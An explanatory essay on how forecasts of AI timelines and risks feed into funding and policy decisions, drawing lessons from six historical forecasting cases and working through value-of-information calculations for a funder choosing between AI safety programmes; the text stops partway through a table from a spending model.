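# How AI forecasts inform funding, policy and strategic decisions

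## What AI forecasts are there, and what does it mean for one to inform a decision?

An AI forecast is a claim about the future of artificial intelligence that events can later prove right or wrong. It may be about when machines will match skilled professionals, how likely an AI system is to cause a disaster, or how much good a safety rule would do. Academics, professional forecasters, AI companies and hobbyists on prediction websites publish AI forecasts. Foundations read them when deciding which research to fund, company boards when deciding how fast to build, and officials when deciding what to regulate.

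Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive have moved much earlier in a few years. AGI means, roughly, AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. The median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. Almost every forecaster defines AGI a little differently, so a date means little without the definition behind it.

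### Dates, risks and the effects of a measure

Forecasts of dates, which people in the field call timelines, get the most attention. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026 that asked when AGI would arrive. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, together with superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-run questions. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

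A forecast year like 2050 is the median of a probability distribution over all possible dates, meaning the forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after it. The experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so half of their probability falls outside that 26-year window.

The 2050 figure and the experts' other dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which they thought only 80% likely. Multiplying the probability attached to each date by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The calculation is rough because the figures are medians of separate answers. Without the assumption, the chance of AGI passes 50% in the late 2050s.

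Distributions over dates are usually lopsided, because AI can arrive only so soon but can be delayed almost indefinitely. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published their own distributions for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Lifland put a 10% chance on this by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Half of his probability therefore falls within a few years, while the rest is spread over decades. In such a distribution the mode, the single most likely date, comes before the median. This is how *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the same group built around its most likely course of events, could have earlier dates than its writers' medians.

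Risk estimates give the probability of a harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. The institute also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the risk at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The estimate depends heavily on how fast AI is assumed to progress, so quoting it without that assumption leaves out an essential part of the forecast.

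Decision-makers also want to know what a given measure would achieve. For its July 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how that risk would change if large language models, the technology behind chatbots, reached certain test scores, and how it would change with safeguards in place. The experts expected the risk to rise substantially if models reached those scores, but to fall almost back to baseline if synthetic DNA screening were combined with safeguards on the models. These estimates are informed opinion, since nobody has measured what the safeguards would do.

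### How far apart the dates stood in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, published much shorter timelines than the panel's in the same year. Its forecasts include two milestones after the Automated Coder. The first is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for the Automated Coder. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covered the later milestones.

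Other forecasts appeared that month. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) discusses superintelligence, which usually means AI that is better than people at nearly everything. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz surveyed the new dates and thought some of the revisions were excessive.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
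| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, by the panel's definition | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
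| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% for 2027 |
| Jurkovic | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Median "perhaps" early 2028 |

Some of the gap between forecasts comes from their definitions. An AI that writes all of a company's code is much less capable than one that outperforms good lawyers, accountants and managers at their jobs. The wording of a question can also move the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. The second date depends on adoption as well as ability, and adoption can be slow.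 When American factories took up electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and an economist's forecast of no large effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be true.

Definitions don't fully explain the differences between forecasts, though. The AI Futures Project sets a higher human standard for Top-Expert-Dominating AI than the panel sets for AGI (top experts rather than the 90th percentile), yet its forecasters give that milestone roughly even odds before 2028. The panel also sets a cost limit and requires a product on sale. Those conditions might account for a few years of the difference, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap of twenty years.

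The AI Futures Project and Jurkovic both assume that nobody deliberately slows development down, while the panel's dates don't depend on that assumption. Another difference is that the panel answered before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR tests AI systems and had unusual access to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

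The revisions that followed were large. Lifland and colleagues concede that in August, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of so big a speed-up by November. In a February note on an older essay, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic had moved the median for AGI out to the end of 2029, but in November brought it back to about the end of 2027. Mowshowitz considered the same report and milestone as the AI Futures Project and still reached a lower estimate. Forecasters therefore disagree about how to read the evidence, and anyone planning around these dates has to allow for that.

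Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were the main exception. They were only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. By October 2026, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems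 and seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, though that solution still awaited formal validation.

Forecasters did correctly predict that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP or employment. Todd's tally also covers a single stretch of fast progress, so its many misses are closer to one large error than to a dozen separate ones. The tally is a reason to move the panel's dates somewhat earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on the short-run questions but have the earlier AGI median, so the groups' short-run accuracy doesn't neatly match their long-run views.

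### What a forecast can do to a decision

Suppose a foundation has set aside money for a ten-year fellowship for AI safety researchers, and its trustees then read a forecast that automated researchers will probably exist by 2027. If they cancel the fellowship and pay for outside inspectors at AI companies instead, the forecast has changed their choice. If they keep the fellowship but spend the money in two years, it has changed only the timing and size of a choice they had already made. If they already wanted to cut the programme to save money and cite the forecast in the press release, it has served only as a justification. The forecast might also lead them to discuss AI at a meeting and then decide on other grounds, or decide nothing, in which case it has only drawn their attention to AI.

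People use "inform" for everything from drawing attention to changing a decision. A forecast has made a difference to what happened only if it changed the choice, or its timing or size. Saying that a forecast drew attention is a much weaker claim, although attention can matter later if it leads someone to commission a study or hire an adviser.

In real cases, it is usually hard to tell whether a forecast informed a decision. In March 2025 Anthropic advised the White House's science office on the government's AI action plan. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company wrote in that advice that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The forecast may have shaped the policies Anthropic recommended, or it may equally have added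 support for policies the company already favoured. Outsiders can't tell which from the document.

A forecast can also be sound, widely read and believed, and still not change any decisions. For example, moving the forecast date of AGI by five years is of no use to someone who would do the same thing either way. Sarma and colleagues point out that two people who accept the same forecast may choose differently because they want different things or face different limits. They also say that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular action would change that chance.

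### Why influence is hard to prove

Much of the evidence forecasters rely on is secret. Anthropic gave METR internal access and METR could publish its main conclusions, but METR discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. So forecasters moved their dates by a year or more based on material that most of them could not examine. Even less evidence is available to someone trying to find out why a board approved a budget.

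Decisions also have many causes, and a forecast often shares its causes with the decision. A striking new model may alarm forecasters and ministers in the same week. If a minister then acts, the forecast looks like the reason because it came first, though the minister may never have read it. The order of events is therefore a poor guide to whether a forecast influenced a decision. On 10 June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute closed a survey in which experts gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already out, but the survey is unlikely to have been the reason.

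People can be wrong about whether a forecast informed their decision. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his work on superforecasters, warns in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that people place great confidence in "the explanations we construct after the fact". An official who acted on instinct, or under pressure from a colleague, can sincerely remember having acted on the forecast. A footnote citing the forecast in a strategy paper can also mislead, because the drafter may have added it after the strategy was settled.

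Better evidence that a forecast informed a decision has to predate the decision. The best would be a dated, written commitment to do one thing if the forecast came out high and another if it came out low. Researchers have already done this with beliefs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the result of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. They also recorded in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. A funder could similarly record in advance how each possible forecast would change its budget.

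Failing that, it helps to have a plan from before the forecast, a plan from after it, and minutes that give the reason for the difference. A comparison with a similar body that never saw the forecast also helps, and exercises can create such comparisons artificially. In wargames in 2024, which Sarma and colleagues cite, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. That is decent evidence that timelines can sway advice, though the players weren't spending real budgets or answering to voters. Testimony from people involved in a decision counts for more when it is awkward for them, as when an executive admits to having wanted the opposite before seeing the forecast. A mention in a speech or a law's preamble, without other evidence, shows only that someone involved knew of the forecast by then.

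## What happened when earlier forecasts steered technology and risk policy?

It is easier to judge whether a forecast informed a decision once the archives are open and the outcome is known. Historians and official investigators have closely studied some of the decisions that governments and utilities made using earlier forecasts of technology and risk. Six of them, from the 1950s to the 1980s, concern missiles, computers, power stations, population, influenza and the ozone layer.

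### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. By the end of the year, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready by the early 1960s, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

The forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs began as a forecast of bombers, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. In the mid-1950s, Air Force analysts estimated the floor space of a Moscow bomber factory, assumed that it ran two shifts and grew steadily more efficient, and added a second factory that they expected to follow. This gave about 500 bombers, which was also roughly the number needed for the attack the analysts thought the Soviets were planning. CIA economists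 then worked out from the planes' tail numbers that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten. The bomber projection collapsed, and Kaplan writes that the Air Force then applied the same number to ICBMs.

Later estimates were lower but still far too high. In February 1960 the agencies projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, when the true number was 4. That August they could not agree on one projection for mid-1963, so they printed three, with 36 dissenting footnotes. The Army and Navy projected 200 missiles, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. The services' figures suited their budgets, since a large Soviet force was the best argument for more Air Force missiles. A CIA analyst calculated that a 500-missile programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find signs of them. But spy planes had covered only part of the country, so the estimators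 did not conclude that there were few missiles.

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower was sceptical, partly because he had sent an aide to find out what had become of the earlier bomber gap. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* explains that his administration could not rebut Kennedy's claim without revealing what American spies could see. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that it took three or four weeks in office to find that the gap was in America's favour. By September 1961, with satellite photographs and a well-placed Soviet informant, intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers.

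The American build-up went ahead anyway. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had thought that 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 launchers for its Minuteman ICBMs and another 656 on submarines (McNamara, 1967, *Mutual Deterrence*). Officials still disagreed about the size of the programme after the estimate was corrected. In November 1961 Taylor told Kennedy that the armed services thought it too small and that some of the president's own staff thought it too big (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*). McNamara had proposed buying 150 Minutemen in the 1963 budget, while the Air Force wanted 650 (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*). Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, therefore overstated the case when he told The Real News Network that after the correction nobody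 asked whether 1,000 Minutemen might be too many. The corrected estimate may have helped McNamara to hold the number down, but it remained far above Eisenhower's figure.

McNamara's 1967 speech suggests a reason, since he argued that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". Planners who follow that rule gain little from a better central estimate unless it also makes the worst plausible case less severe. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) concludes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, which seems fair.

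The form of the estimates caused some of the harm. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that for most of the period the estimates described how many missiles the Soviets could build, and the public took this as the number they would build. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimates, admitted in a 1961 draft briefing that the evidence on production was so thin that the estimators would have preferred to give no numbers. Many people who relied on the estimates also never saw the dissents. From 1959, strategists at RAND, which worked for the Air Force, saw only Air Force figures. They tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and thought this more than reasonable, with no way of knowing that some agencies expected 50.

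### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

*Introduction to the fifth generation* recounts that in October 1981 Japan's trade ministry held a conference to announce a national project to build what it called the fifth generation of computers. The ministry wanted machines that could reason and converse in ordinary language. This was a goal, but people abroad treated it as a forecast of what Japan would soon have. *Project START* lists the MCC research consortium in the United States, ESPRIT in Europe and Alvey in Britain as responses to "Japan's challenge".

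The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in October 1983. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), presented the programme as a chance to use recent advances in computing to solve military problems. Two of the programme's leaders disagreed about how to sell it. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Robert Kahn thought technical progress was too uncertain to promise particular products. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, was willing to promise them, and he won over Washington. The products included a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots.

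The Pentagon had spent about $1 billion on the programme by the time it closed in 1993. It missed its overall goals but met some specific targets, according to the website AIWS. The magazine Tokyo Weekender treats the Japanese project as a failure too. Neither failure was ruinous, because both governments were funding research, which tends to produce something useful, and they could stop funding it.

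It isn't clear how much the Japanese plan changed American policy. DARPA wanted a bigger computing budget, and the threat from Japan may have served mainly as a justification that Congress would accept. Promising specific products had a clearer effect. It made the programme easier to fund than admitting the uncertainty would have, but it also committed DARPA to targets that one of its own leading computer scientists didn't think anyone could set.

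### Nuclear plants in the Pacific Northwest

In 1969, the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from the dams of the American Northwest, forecast that the region would need more electricity than its rivers could supply. The agency called for 20 nuclear plants of 1,000 megawatts each to meet demand through 1990, according to an article in the magazine Financial History (2022). The Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of local utilities, took on five of them.

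A trade group of utilities produced the regional demand forecast by adding up the separate forecasts of more than 115 Bonneville customers, without serious economic modelling, according to Financial History. In 1974 the group forecast average demand of 19,199 megawatts for 1981–82. Three years later it cut that forecast by 7%, to 17,789 megawatts. The reduction was more than the full output of one of the planned plants.

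By then the Supply System had started on its fourth and fifth plants. It sold its first $15 million of notes for them in August 1974, before many of the utilities had agreed to take part. Bonneville's administrator warned in June 1976 that by mid-1983 the agency might be unable to meet the utilities' needs. The utilities signed contracts to back the plants, and the Supply System later issued $2.25 billion in bonds for them, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983).

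The Supply System cancelled both plants before finishing them. In June 1983, Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had legal authority to sign the contracts, and in August the utilities refused to pay the interest. The SEC (1988), which regulates American securities markets, called this the largest default on publicly issued securities in the country's history. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, blames faulty forecasts, mismanagement and huge cost overruns, and notes that the region's customers will be paying off debt on unfinished nuclear plants until 2044.

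The errors in the 115 forecasts didn't cancel out when the forecasts were added together, because the utilities all expected steady growth and their forecasts weren't fully separate. In 1982 the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that Bonneville had helped small customers with their forecasts, contributed to the regional total, defended that total as valid and supported its customers in joining plants 4 and 5. Adding up local figures also left nobody responsible for asking how customers would respond when the cost of the new plants raised their bills.

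### China's one-child policy

In 1970 Chinese women were having almost six children on average. By the late 1970s the figure was below three, after a government campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. Song Jian, one of China's leading missile scientists, then began studying population. He and a colleague calculated that if women kept having three children each, China would have more than 3 billion people by 2050.

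The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has made the main case that this work shaped policy. Her *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science. *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) follows Song between 1978 and 1980. Song borrowed ideas from the Club of Rome, known for its 1972 warning that growth would exhaust the world's resources, and reworked them with cybernetics, the mathematics of control systems. She argues that the resources of defence science and the confidence of an elite scientist allowed Song to do this "boldly and arbitrarily".

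The dates are a problem for this account, because Song and his colleague published their projection in 1980, after the leadership had decided on a one-child limit in 1979. The leadership had also been pressing families to have fewer children, sometimes by force, for most of a decade. Song may have influenced officials before publishing, and the projections may explain why they chose a limit of one child when others were arguing for two. But the projections could equally have given scientific authority to a policy the leadership already wanted.

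The government kept the limit for 35 years and enforced it with fines and with sterilisations and abortions, many of them forced. Fertility fell far below the level that keeps a population stable, and since 2022 the population has been shrinking. It is hard to say how much of this the policy caused, since most of the fall in fertility came before it.

Song's figure of 3 billion was a projection of the population if fertility stayed at three children per woman, with no estimate of how likely that was. Fertility had just halved in ten years, so that rate was a poor guess for the next seventy. Anyone who read the projection as a forecast would have greatly overestimated how large the population would grow without the policy.

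### The 1976 swine flu programme

Early in 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus of the 1918 pandemic. On 15 March David Mathews, the US health secretary, wrote that there "will be" a major epidemic that autumn and that projections put the American death toll at one million, according to HuffPost. A week later, President Ford's advisers told him only that a pandemic was "possible" and its probability "unknown", according to the chapter *Ford Announces* in the official history of the affair. Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, refused to give a number.

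After consulting outside scientists, President Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, and the disease never reappeared, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). Officials stopped the programme in December after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal.

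The advice to vaccinate could have been right even though no epidemic came. If the chance of an epidemic was one in ten, for example, an epidemic was unlikely but vaccination could still have been worthwhile. Nobody can judge the advice by the odds, because the advisers never gave Ford a probability.

Some of the scientists had written down their probabilities as a favour to a colleague who was writing an academic paper. Their numbers differed, but nobody showed them to the president. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that this mattered because when two experts give different numbers, people ask why, and the experts have to explain their reasoning. When experts use words like "possible", they can seem to agree without finding out whether they do. One of Ford's budget officials, who talked to the scientists privately, found "no discernible dissent".

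Neustadt and Fineberg also fault the officials for deciding more in March than they had to, and for making no plans to reconsider. The government could have ordered the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus came back before injecting anyone. The argument against waiting was that influenza might spread faster than doctors could vaccinate. That worry was reasonable, but officials could have examined it separately from whether to buy the vaccine.

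### The ozone layer

In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists forecast the damage with computer models of the atmosphere. While governments were negotiating a treaty, the United Nations Environment Programme brought modellers together to compare results for the same possible controls on CFCs, using the same assumptions about growth in CFC use. Delegates could then see each option's predicted effect on the ozone layer and how far the models disagreed.

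The models of ozone depletion were not especially good, and none had predicted the hole over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985. Governments still signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, committing to freeze and later halve their use of the main CFCs.

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires governments to assess the treaty's controls from 1990 and at least every four years after that, according to the UN's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*. Expert panels supply the scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence. The panels began work before the first deadline, and a draft report by UNEP (1989) compared several ways of phasing out CFCs, with different assumptions about the chemicals that would replace them. The panels' main conclusion was that governments had to strengthen the treaty, according to UNEP's *Final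 Report* of the talks that followed. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and they later brought the date forward.

Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the Montreal Protocol. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over much of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, according to projections in the *Montreal Protocol* article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

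### Which features went with better outcomes

The Montreal Protocol is the clear success among the six. This may be because its forecasts were better, the decision was easier to change, independent estimates were available, or someone had scheduled a review.

| Case | How the forecast did | Rival estimates | Could the decision be undone? | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 | Several, but many users saw only the highest | Partly | Of the estimate, not the missile programme |
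| Strategic Computing | Overall goals missed | Doubts inside DARPA | Yes | Through budgets only |
| Northwest nuclear plants | Demand greatly overstated | None that carried weight | Not once the bonds were sold | Of the forecast, not the contracts |
| One-child policy | Assumed that fertility would stay at three | Plans for a two-child rule | Not for the families affected | None |
| Swine flu | No probability given | Scientists' numbers, not shown to Ford | Not after the injection | None |
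| Ozone layer | Missed the Antarctic hole | Several models, run on the same options | Yes, limits could tighten or loosen | At least every four years |

Forecast accuracy doesn't explain the pattern. The ozone models failed to predict the chemicals' most dramatic effect, but the treaty still worked. The missile estimates were wrong by a far larger factor than the electricity forecasts, but only the electricity forecasts led to a default. Accuracy still mattered in some cases. A sound forecast of electricity demand would probably have stopped plants 4 and 5, because the expected shortage was the reason for building them.

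Rival estimates helped only when decision-makers could see and compare them. In 1960, the Army and Navy had the most accurate estimates of Soviet missiles, but others dismissed their numbers as self-serving because a small Soviet force would have left more money for those two services. A forecaster's stake in the answer is a good reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't prove the forecast wrong. UNEP avoided much of this trouble by giving every modelling team the same options to test.

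The clearest difference between these cases is whether people had agreed to review the commitment as well as the forecast. American agencies revised their missile estimates every year and had largely corrected them by September 1961. The Northwest utilities also kept revising their demand forecast, which was falling by 1977. Both commitments continued because nobody was obliged to reconsider them. Under the Montreal Protocol, new evidence went to the same governments that set the limits, on a fixed date, with a procedure for changing them. Being able to reverse a decision was not enough. Kennedy could have cut the missile programme after the correction, and his staff raised the possibility, but he was free to let it go ahead.

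Six cases can't establish much more than this. Only one, the CFC treaty, went well, and it had good comparisons, adjustable limits and scheduled reviews, so we can't separate their effects. The treaty also had other advantages, since a few companies made most CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and the Antarctic ozone hole alarmed people more than a demand curve does.

The cases are also famous, which usually means that something went wrong. In the other five, people overestimated a threat, a need or a technology. The cases leave out warnings that people wrongly ignored, and sound forecasts that led to sensible decisions, which historians have less reason to write about. This selection could mislead a reader into concluding that alarming forecasts are usually exaggerated. Recent AI forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, as Todd's comparison showed.

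## How much is a better AI forecast worth?

Economists judge a forecast by its value of information, which is how much someone's choices can be expected to improve from having it before deciding. By that measure, a sound forecast of the Northwest's electricity demand would have been worth more than the corrected missile estimate of 1961. The missile estimate was a far bigger gain in accuracy, but it changed plans much less than the electricity forecast would have.

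To calculate it, a decision-maker lists the possible actions and the possible states of the world, gives each state a probability P(s), and puts a number v(a, s) on how well action a would turn out in state s. Without further information, the best they can do is to pick the action with the highest average. If they could learn the true state first, they would pick the best action for that state. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference between the two averages, where maxₐ means the value of the best available action:

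EVPI = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ v(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · v(a, s)

Real forecasts are sometimes wrong. Suppose a forecast comes as one of several messages m, such as "soon" or "late". The decision-maker uses the message to revise each probability from P(s) to P(s | m), and only then chooses. The expected value of imperfect information (EVII) is:

EVII = Σₘ P(m) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | m) · v(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · v(a, s)

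The expected value of imperfect information (EVII) is never more than the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). It is zero if the same action is best for every possible forecast. If decision-makers know how reliable the forecast is, EVII is never negative, because they can always ignore the forecast. But someone who trusts a poor forecast too much can end up worse off by using it. Both formulas leave out the cost of the forecast.

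### A funder with two programmes

Suppose a funder can pay for a fast programme, such as inspectors at AI companies, or a slow one, such as training new researchers. The value of each depends on when powerful AI arrives.

| | AI comes soon | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Fast programme | 10 | 2 |
| Slow programme | 1 | 8 |

Let p be the probability the funder assigns to AI coming soon. The fast programme is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p on average, and the slow one p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 7p. The two are equal at p = 0.4, so the funder should pick the fast programme if p is higher and the slow one if p is lower.

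At p = 0.5 the fast programme is worth 6 and the slow one 4.5, so the funder picks the fast one. With perfect information, the funder would run the fast programme if AI were coming soon and get 10, and otherwise run the slow one and get 8. That averages 9, so perfect information adds 3. Multiplying the chance that the fast programme is a mistake (one half) by the loss from that mistake (8 − 2 = 6) also gives 3.

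Now suppose a forecast is right 80% of the time, whether AI is coming soon or late. Half the time the forecast will be "soon", which raises the funder's credence in "soon" to 0.8 and makes the fast programme worth 8.4. The other half it will be "late", the credence falls to 0.2, and the funder switches to the slow programme, which is worth 6.6. The average is 7.5, so the forecast adds 1.5.

A forecast that is right 60% of the time adds nothing. If the forecast is "soon", the funder's credence in "soon" rises to 0.6 and the funder keeps the fast programme, now worth 6.8. If the forecast is "late", the credence falls to 0.4, where both programmes are worth 5.2, so switching gains nothing. The average of 6.8 and 5.2 is 6, the same as the expected value without the forecast. Either forecast moves the funder's credence by ten points, but neither makes the other programme the better choice. Above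 60%, each extra ten points of accuracy adds 0.75.

The value also depends on where the funder starts:

| Credence in "soon" | Best choice without a forecast | Its value | Perfect information adds | 80%-accurate forecast adds | 60%-accurate forecast adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Slow | 7.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Slow | 5.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Either | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | Fast | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
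| 0.7 | Fast | 7.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Fast | 9.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

A forecast is worth most to a funder whose credence that AI is near is 40%, the flip point at which the programmes look equally good. The 80%-accurate forecast is worth nothing to a funder whose credence is above about 73% or below about 14%, because neither possible result would change the choice. A foundation that is 90% sure AI is near can therefore reasonably decline to pay for it.

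That conclusion depends on the foundation's 90% being right. If its staff are overconfident and the right number is 50%, the forecast is worth 1.5 to them, but they will calculate that it is worth nothing. The formulas value information using the decision-maker's own beliefs, so overconfidence can make the people who most need a better forecast unwilling to buy one.

### Why small updates matter little

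In this example, a small change in the forecast can reverse the decision. A funder whose estimate of p falls from 0.42 to 0.38 switches from the fast programme to the slow one. But the gain from switching is 15 × |p − 0.4|, which is only 0.3 here because the two programmes are nearly equal in value when p is near 0.4.

Most funders can also divide their money, and the returns to each programme usually diminish because the best projects get funded first. Suppose the fast programme now produces results only if AI comes soon, the slow one only if it comes late, and each needs four times the money to achieve twice as much. If a share x of the budget goes to the fast programme, the expected result is 10p√x + 8(1 − p)√(1 − x). At p = 0.5, the best split gives the fast programme 61% of the budget.

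| Credence moves from 0.5 to | Best share for the fast programme | Gain from changing the split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 70% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 78% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 20% |

An update of ten points moves 17% of the budget and improves the result by less than 2%. The reason is that at the best split, the last dollar does equally well in either programme, so moving a few dollars either way hardly matters. For small changes the gain grows roughly with the square of the update, and doubling the update from five points to ten makes it about four times as large. (Some funders split their money for a different reason, because they can't decide between conflicting worldviews.)

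### A model of spending on AI safety

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, made this kind of calculation for AI safety funding. In the model, one funder decides how much to spend each year on research and on putting its results into practice. Unspent money earns a return, but it is no use if AGI arrives first. The funder wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well, with a discount for later years. Cook also built a version about people instead of money, in which a community can either build up its capacity or "crunch", meaning use it up on urgent work.

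Cook compared two views of when AGI would arrive. The short one had a median of 2027. The medium one was the Metaculus forecast of the time, with a median of 2039. For each, Cook worked out the best plan, and then how well that plan would do if the other view were correct. These are the results if making AGI go well is of medium difficulty:

| Version | Correct view | Result with the plan for the other view | Result with the right plan | Gain |
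|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money | Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | Short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity | Medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

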